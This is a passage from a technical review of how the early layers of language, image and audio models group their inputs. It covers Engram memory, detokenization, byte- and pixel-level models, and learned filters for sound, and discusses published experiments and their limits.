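| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the results table gives it as 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

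Because the two models are the same size, extra parameters cannot explain the difference. Memory could replace experts only up to a point. In smaller models, loss was lowest when memory made up 20 to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token, and it rose again when memory's share was much larger.

A separate experiment moved a single memory of 1.6 billion parameters through the 12 layers of a smaller model. The memory worked best at layer 2, ahead of layer 1 and all deeper layers, with a loss of 1.770 against 1.808 for the model without memory. The comparison between positions is fair, but the comparison with the model without memory is not matched for size, because the memory was added to a model of 3 billion parameters. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

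Cheng and colleagues explain this as a compromise. The memory should come before the model has used several layers to recognise the phrase, but the gate needs context from at least one round of attention.

### Are the early layers really relieved?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that with Engram, the early layers no longer need to rebuild stored patterns, which leaves more of the network for other work. They support this with two measurements on the 27-billion-parameter models.

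In one test, the residual stream after each layer was converted directly into a prediction of the next token, and that prediction was compared with the model's final one. With Engram, the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one than without it. But a table of token combinations like Engram's can produce this effect without any word assembly. The vector for "Barack Obama" could raise the probability of the words that usually come next, as in n-gram models, which predicted text from counts.

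The other measurement, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. The score falls if, for example, the vectors for two cities are close together in one layer and far apart in the other. At the last tokens of named entities, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the baseline. This could happen because the memory supplied the identity of the name early, or because it supplied facts about the named person or place that the baseline retrieves later. A high CKA score does not distinguish between these explanations.

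With its memory switched off after training, the model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 93% on C3, a Chinese reading test, and at least 81% on the other reading tests reported. If word assembly had depended entirely on the memory, the reading scores should have fallen sharply too, because a model can't answer questions about a text whose words it can't recognise. The ordinary blocks apparently still assemble most words, and the memory seems to hold much factual knowledge. This evidence is limited because guessing can earn points on multiple-choice reading tests, and the researchers warn that removing the memory after training disturbs the rest of the model.

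Results on long texts support their explanation better. In a test that hides several facts in a long text and asks for all of them, accuracy rose from 84.2% for the baseline to 97.0% with Engram. An earlier version of the Engram model, chosen to match the baseline's training loss, showed the same gain, so the gain doesn't merely reflect a better model overall. If attention no longer has to join neighbouring tokens, it could attend to tokens further back. But the study did not measure which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the same model did slightly worse than the baseline at finding a single hidden fact (97.6% against 100%).

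The gates also work as intended in the published examples, opening at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". However, each token has eight gates, and the researchers selected the ones that showed this most clearly.

None of these measurements tracks detokenization itself. Busigin and Pinter used patching to trace word assembly in ordinary models, and the same method would work on the Engram models. If the memory takes over joining the pieces of a word, copying the early attention output from one split word to another should have much less effect in the model with Engram than in the baseline.

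### Giving the model whole words instead

When a word is added to the vocabulary, the model no longer has to assemble it from several tokens. This is most needed for languages that tokenizers split heavily. Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English to encode the same content, and more than four times as many for Hindi.

*Defragmenting Language Models*, by Mehta and colleagues, uses the model's early layers to choose new tokens and give them starting vectors. Its method, FragMend, applies the repetition test to the vector at every fragment and records which pieces of a word the model writes out. For "Layla", which is split into "L", "ay" and "la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the first layer and the whole name from the fifth. FragMend adds both partial and whole words as tokens. When the same piece occurs in several words, it uses the vector from the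 earliest layer at which repetition succeeded, and it gives priority to vectors from complete words over those from parts of longer words.

Some of these choices had large effects on scores in a Gujarati reading test. Taking the earliest vector instead of the average raised the score from 50.1% to 55.0%. Leaving out new tokens shorter than three characters raised it further, to 68.2%, because such short tokens can interfere with the existing splits.

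With only 1,000 training sequences, FragMend found two to three times as many new units as the method from *From Tokens to Words*, which adds only complete words. It also saved more tokens than that method in Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, with no loss of performance. Mehta and colleagues then briefly trained the embeddings and left every other weight unchanged. The later layers can therefore work with a word that was joined before it entered the model.

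The method works less well where the model's own early processing is poor. In languages that Qwen3 does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, performance dropped consistently. For languages in the Latin alphabet, initializing a new whole-word token with the average of its fragments' embeddings usually worked better than using vectors from the early layers.

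## Is it the kind of data or its encoding that decides what the first layers do?

Image networks and language models differ both in their data and in how designers encode it as numbers. Comparing AlexNet with Llama 2 therefore can't show whether edge filters and word assembly come from the data itself or from its encoding.

| | First layer of an image network | Early blocks of a language model |
|---|---|---|
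| Input | Continuous: close pixel values mean similar brightness | Discrete: neighbouring token numbers have nothing in common |
| Operation | One linear filter, with the same weights for every image | Attention that depends on the tokens, then an MLP |
| Reach | A small fixed window | Any earlier token, though mostly nearby ones |
| What training produces | Tens of filters, many of them rotated or rescaled versions of a few shapes | A long list of combinations specific to particular words and names |
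| Depth | One layer | Usually several blocks |
| What the designer fixes | The window and the shared weights | Where the text is split |

The long list of combinations that language models learn probably comes from the kind of data. Edges occur at every angle and size, so a rotated edge filter is still useful, and a formula with a few adjustable numbers can describe a set of such filters. No such formula relates "sapiens" to "libertarian". The meaning of a string of letters is largely a matter of convention, so a model has to learn most words one by one, however the text is encoded.

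The other differences could be due to the encoding. Researchers can test this by changing the encoding of the same data, for example by giving a language model single letters or an image network single pixels.

### The tokenizer as a first stage

Neighbouring letters are partly redundant, as neighbouring pixels are. In English text, "u" almost always follows "q", so the "u" adds little information. Byte-pair encoding merges such frequent pairs before training starts. An image network reduces the redundancy between pixels during training, through the partial whitening that Chowers and Weiss measured in its first layer.

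The tokenizer may already do some of the processing that a first layer would otherwise do. On this view, detokenization only rejoins words that the tokenizer has split, and a language model whose tokenizer kept words whole would not need it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, measured how much redundancy a tokenizer removes. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters each, one on ordinary tokens and the other on bytes, the units in which computers store text. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and a plain English letter takes one byte.

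The researchers then measured how well each model predicted a text. If a model gives the correct next byte a probability p, its loss on that byte is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 0.014 bits for 0.99. For the token model, they divided each token's loss evenly among its bytes.

| Cost of a byte | Share of bytes, byte model | Share of bytes, token model |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.001 bits | 23.3% | 1.5% |
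| At most 0.1 bits | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| More than 4 bits | 7.4% | 2.4% |

More than half the bytes had almost no loss under the byte model, while a few had very high loss. When Wang and colleagues averaged these losses over the bytes of each token, the distribution closely matched that of the token model. The tokenizer therefore mostly groups a surprising byte with the predictable ones that follow it. In an invented example, the "M" of "Mozart" might have a loss of 7 bits, the "o" 2 bits and the other letters zero. As one token, the name has a loss of 9 bits, or 1.5 per byte.

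The total amount of information stays the same, because a reversible tokenizer loses none. But averaging over any short spans would even out the amounts of information to some degree, so the close match is not specific to byte-pair encoding.

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) also treats tokenizers as a way to build in the assumption that neighbouring inputs belong together. It compares them with the small windows of convolutional networks and the patches of vision transformers.

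The repair account explains why a model has to join "err" and "or", but not why it joins "Star" and "Wars". Both parts are whole words, yet their identity fades in Llama 2's early layers when they form a name. Neurons in the Pythia models likewise respond to "social security". Even with a vocabulary of whole words, a model would still have to work out that such combinations mean something their parts do not. So models could be joining word fragments because of the tokenizer, and whole words because of language itself.

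### Finding words without a tokenizer

A model that takes bytes as input has no bad tokenizer splits to repair, but its input isn't grouped into words either. If words and phrases are natural units of language, the model should learn to group bytes into them without a tokenizer.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, built a model called H-Net that learns where to divide the text. Its encoder has four layers that read the bytes in order and keep a running summary. For each position t, a routing module then compares two vectors computed from the encoder's outputs, q(t) for the current byte and k(t − 1) for the one before:

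p(t) = ½ · (1 − cosine similarity of q(t) and k(t − 1))

A new chunk begins wherever p is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives a p of 0.1, so the chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.4 gives a p of 0.7, so a new one starts. Only the vectors at the boundaries go on to the main network, which contains most of the parameters. A separate decoder turns the results back into bytes.

H-Net learns where to split text into chunks while learning to predict the next byte, without being given word boundaries. An extra training term sets a target for the average chunk length. The design therefore guarantees that there will be chunks, but training determines where they fall.

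In Hwang and colleagues' sample texts, most chunk boundaries fall at spaces, and the model often separates words even when the spaces are removed. Its chunks average 4.8 bytes, which is below the target of 6 and close to the 4.6-byte average of GPT-2's tokens. A version with two rounds of chunking also groups some words into phrases, such as "the backbone" and "such as". This supports the idea that joining words is useful whatever the tokenizer does. The samples don't show how often the boundaries match words or phrases in general.

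Learned chunks also predict text well. The table compares models with the same computing cost, using the average cost in bits per byte:

| Model | Units in the main network | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | GPT-2 tokens | 0.756 |
| Plain byte transformer | Single bytes | 0.859 |
| H-Net variant | Fixed chunks of 6 bytes | 0.780 |
| H-Net, one round | Learned chunks | 0.755 |
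| H-Net, two rounds | Learned chunks of chunks | 0.743 |

The plain byte transformer did much worse, but it had only 210 million parameters to the token model's 760 million, because its longer sequences used up the computing budget. The fixed and learned chunks are a better comparison. The learned chunks, which follow the text, work better than the fixed ones, which are of equal length. This suggests that the learned boundaries reflect something in the data.

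*Byte Latent Transformer*, a 2024 paper by Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, uses a different rule for the boundaries.

 A separate small language model reads the text beforehand and calculates its uncertainty about each next byte, the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over the 256 possible bytes v. A new patch starts wherever H exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" forms a patch of its own, and a second patch runs from "e" to the end of the name. Predictability alone can therefore mark out a unit longer than a word. But the small model draws these boundaries before the main model sees the text, so they are evidence about English, not about what the main model's first layers learn.

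### How much work is left for the first layers?

Pagnoni and colleagues also varied the number of layers that process bytes before the main model. Like Engram, their model can look up vectors for short sequences, in this case sequences of three to eight bytes. They tested models with 1 billion parameters, keeping the total of encoder and decoder layers at ten:

| Lookup table | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Bits per byte |
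|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 9 | 0.850 |
| No | 5 | 5 | 0.843 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0.844 |
| Yes | 3 | 7 | 0.824 |
| Yes | 1 | 9 | 0.822 |

Without the table, the model did slightly better with five encoder layers than with one. With the table, one encoder layer was enough, and the other four were more useful in the decoder. Adding the table to a five-layer encoder made almost no difference. We would expect these results if the table and the extra encoder layers recognised the same local combinations. But the test measures only how well the whole model predicts text, so it can't confirm what either of them computes.

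Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, trained small 12-layer models in which some layers worked on every byte and others on only one position per word. A model with one byte-level layer, ten word-level layers and a final byte-level layer averaged 39.8% on three general language tests, compared with 41.2% for a model that worked on bytes throughout. One layer may therefore be enough to build usable word vectors, at least when spaces mark the boundaries, but the evidence is weak because all the models scored low.

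The same two models differed far more on tasks such as inserting or swapping letters, where they averaged 0.1% and 62.6%. When Edman and Fraser let attention in the ten middle layers use every byte again, the lower score rose to 44.0%, although the MLPs still worked only at word level. Later layers apparently need access to the individual letters, because the word vectors do not provide them in a usable form.

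Neither experiment shows what a byte model does when nothing in its design favours words. Wang and colleagues studied this in their byte model, whose 28 layers all work on every byte. They gave it phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" twice in a row, without spaces, and recorded which letters of the first copy it attended to while predicting the second. In the intermediate layers, attention concentrated near the ends of words. The model attended to the same position while predicting several letters in a row, so the vector there probably contained information about more than one letter. Llama 2 similarly combines the fragments of a split word at the last fragment.

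Wang and colleagues then made some layers work on spans of about four bytes instead of single bytes, without retraining the model. They averaged the vectors in each span, ran the chosen layers on the averages and added the changes back to the byte vectors. Performance stayed close to normal when layers 21 to 27 worked this way, but it did not recover when the altered stretch began before about layer 17.

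The same averaging badly damaged the token model at nearly every depth. This contrast with the byte model is less informative than it looks, because averaging four tokens, or roughly 15 letters and spaces, mixes two or three words, while averaging four bytes usually stays within one or two.

Layer 17 is much deeper than the second block, where Llama 2 does most of its joining, but these tests don't show when the byte model first assembles a word. Attention during copying shows when the model uses the information, which it may have gathered much earlier, and the averaging test started no earlier than layer 5. The model also receives vectors for short byte sequences before its first layer, and most of its layers contain a convolution over 16 bytes, so some joining could happen without ordinary attention.

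Busigin and Pinter's patching method could settle this, with pairs of words that differ only in their first letters.

### Languages that tokenizers split heavily

Some languages allow a similar test within an ordinary language model. Each character of the Amharic script takes three bytes, so the three-character greeting *selam* takes nine. Edman and Fraser note that tokenizers typically have no merges for this script, so the same weights process Amharic as bytes and English as words and word pieces.

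The encoding affects what language models can do. Edman and Fraser cite an earlier study in which token-based models scored nearly 100% on letter-manipulation tasks in Amharic, though they had seen very little Amharic in training. Models do much worse on such tasks in English, where one token combines several letters.

There is less evidence about how the early layers build words in such languages. Judging by the vocabulary experiment in *From Tokens to Words*, Llama 2-7B seems to assemble Arabic words, but FragMend, which also relies on early-layer vectors, lowered performance in Amharic. Joining fragments may therefore depend on how much text in a language the model has seen, as well as on how finely the tokenizer splits that text.

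Translation scores point to a cost of heavy splitting. Pagnoni and colleagues trained their byte model and a model with Llama 3's tokenizer on the same amount of text, both with 8 billion parameters. They scored translations into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Language | Llama 3 tokenizer | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 41.3 | 42.0 |
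| Bengali | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Georgian | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Amharic | 1.3 | 3.1 |

The byte model gained most in languages that already had low scores. This fits the idea that its encoder builds better units than the tokenizer provides, but the two models also differ in design, and most of these translations are still poor. Translation scores can't show whether the improvement comes from the first layers. Testing that would require following the same words through the layers in a language where the tokenizer splits words little and one where it splits them a lot.

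### Text drawn as an image

Pixel-based language models change the encoding more radically. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, which draws the text as a picture of 368 × 368 pixels, cuts it into 529 patches of 16 × 16, and learns to fill in hidden patches. The first step in these models, described in *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026), is the same patch embedding as in a vision transformer. So although the data are language, the first layer is a set of linear filters applied to continuous values, as in an image network.

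The first layer of PIXEL, which reads text as images, could learn edge filters, since letters consist of strokes with sharp edges. But printed text, unlike photographs, has hardly any gradual shading, its strokes come in few widths, and the same shapes recur exactly. If the statistics of the pixels determine the filters, PIXEL's filters should have a different energy profile from those of a network trained on photographs. The published task scores don't test this prediction.

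In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) examined the patch vectors. In the original method, the same letters can fall at different places in a patch. Moving an "e" one pixel to the right produces a new patch with the same meaning, so the model has to learn that many slightly different pictures are equivalent. Lotz and colleagues instead drew the text in pairs of characters, so that the same pair always looks the same.

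The new method improved results on sentence-level tasks, and a model with 22 million parameters matched the original model with 86 million. It also made the patch vectors depend on how often each patch occurs. Lotz and colleagues compare this effect with token-based models. One hundred characters form at most 10,000 pairs, so the possible inputs are close to a vocabulary, although each entry is an image. This suggests that some properties of token embeddings come from repeated, discrete units in the data and don't require a lookup table.

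A pair of letters is only part of most words, so later layers would have to combine several patches. We can't tell from these results whether they do this the way Llama 2 does. *PIXAR* (2024) extended the approach to generating text and reported that its model was still behind token-based ones, but its scores don't show what the early layers compute.

### Images read one pixel at a time

Nguyen and colleagues made the opposite change by giving a vision transformer one pixel per token, so its first learned linear map receives only three numbers, for red, green and blue. This map can contain colour-contrast units but not edge filters, because an edge is a difference between pixels.

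Using single pixels instead of patches did not make the model less accurate. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 28 × 28 pixels, it classified 76.1% correctly with single pixels and 75.7% with 2 × 2 patches. On CIFAR-100, a smaller version of the model reached 86.4% with single pixels and 83.7% with patches. The model had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours, so it had to learn the layout of the image from the data. The pictures were small because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

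The encoding therefore determines whether the first linear map can detect edges. A network whose first map cannot detect them can still learn to recognise objects, but it must combine pixels through attention, as a language model combines word fragments.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the first four layers of the pixel model mostly attended to small groups of pixels. They also measured the distance from each pixel to the centre of the region it attended to. If a pixel at position 0 attends equally to positions 8 and 10, the centre is at 9, so the distance is 9. If it attends equally to −9 and 9, the centre is at 0, so the distance is 0 even though both attended pixels are far away. In the first layer, this distance was often large. A convolutional filter always covers a window around its own position, so the first layer of the pixel model does not simply work like one.

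Some early attention maps already separated an object from its background, which may be possible from colour alone, without detecting edges. Nguyen and colleagues did not test for edge detectors. These could exist somewhere in the early blocks, as line detectors do in ordinary vision transformers.

Another experiment treated pixel values as a vocabulary, giving each of the 256 possible values in each colour its own learned vector, 768 in all. As with token numbers, 127 then had no built-in similarity to 128. Accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%. Discrete input therefore doesn't hinder learning from images, although the experiment doesn't show whether the early layers changed.

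### Grouping pixels and grouping letters

Cutting an image into patches resembles tokenization, because both group neighbouring inputs before the first transformer block. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much this grouping matters by swapping pixels before cutting images into patches of 16 × 16, using the same swaps for every image. Each patch still had 256 pixels, and the model could in principle learn to undo the swaps, but accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6% when almost every pixel had moved. Accuracy was still 81.2% when the pixels stayed in place but the model had no information about the positions of the patches.

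So a poor grouping can be hard for later layers to repair, in images as in text. Nguyen and colleagues suggest another reason for the drop. After shuffling, the same weights no longer detect the same pattern everywhere in the image, as they still do in their single-pixel model.

Replacing square image patches with irregular regions of similar pixels lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.3% with one algorithm and to 78.9% with another. In H-Net, text chunks that followed the content worked better than chunks of equal length. This difference may come from the data. Words have clear beginnings and ends and vary in length, while an edge can cross an image anywhere, and a regular grid of filters covers every position. But the two tests are not equivalent, because fixed algorithms drew the irregular regions, while H-Net learned its boundaries.

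Models that take both text and images could provide a closer comparison. Adept's Fuyu-8B (2023) has no separate vision encoder. It passes image patches through a linear map into the same transformer blocks as the text. An experimenter could check whether the early blocks of such a model combine lines from neighbouring patches while joining fragments of words, and whether the same attention heads do both. Benchmark scores can't be used to tell, because a model could reach the same score either way.

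### Sound

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 per second for speech. Like pixel values, they are continuous and usually similar to their neighbours, but they come in a sequence, as text does.

In 2006, Evan Smith and Michael Lewicki applied sparse coding to natural sounds. They described a sound as a sum of brief patterns that start at particular times:

x(t) ≈ Σ s(i) · φ(i)(t − τ(i))

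Here φ(i) is the pattern used for event i, τ(i) its starting time and s(i) its strength. The algorithm learned a set of patterns that described the sounds with as few events as possible. *Neurobiology* (2006), a commentary published in *Nature* at the time, explains that if the ear uses an efficient code, the sparsest description of natural sounds should predict the shape of the ear's filters.

The learned patterns closely resembled filters that physiologists had measured in the auditory nerve. Each was a wave of one main frequency that rose quickly and faded slowly. Engineers often approximate such filters by multiplying a wave by a curve such as t³e^(−t), which takes 1.6 units of time to rise from half its maximum to its peak and 2.5 to fall back to half. The bell curve of a Gabor filter, by contrast, is symmetrical. This difference fits the data, because many sounds begin abruptly and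 die away, while an edge in a photograph has no preferred direction.

Earlier work by Lewicki tests the role of the data more directly. In 2002, he used independent component analysis to learn filters from different kinds of sound, keeping the encoding and method the same. Animal calls produced filters that were long waves, each with a narrow range of frequencies. Environmental sounds such as cracking twigs produced filters that were shorter at higher frequencies. Only the filters learned from a mixture of the two matched measurements from the auditory nerve. So different data can lead to different filters even when the encoding stays the same.

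Neural networks trained on an ordinary task can also learn frequency filters from raw sound. In 2014, Sander Dieleman and Benjamin Schrauwen trained convolutional networks to label music from the waveform, and many first-layer filters became selective for particular frequencies. These networks did not outperform ones given a ready-made frequency analysis.

A recording can contain the same words as a text, so speech makes it possible to separate language from its usual encoding. In 2021, Ankita Pasad and colleagues examined wav2vec 2.0, a model from Meta that learns from raw speech without transcripts. Its earliest transformer layers mostly represented acoustic properties, and information about word identity and meaning was strongest further in. A spoken word can span thousands of pressure values, so the model has to combine much more input to recognise a word than Llama 2 does when it joins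 two tokens.
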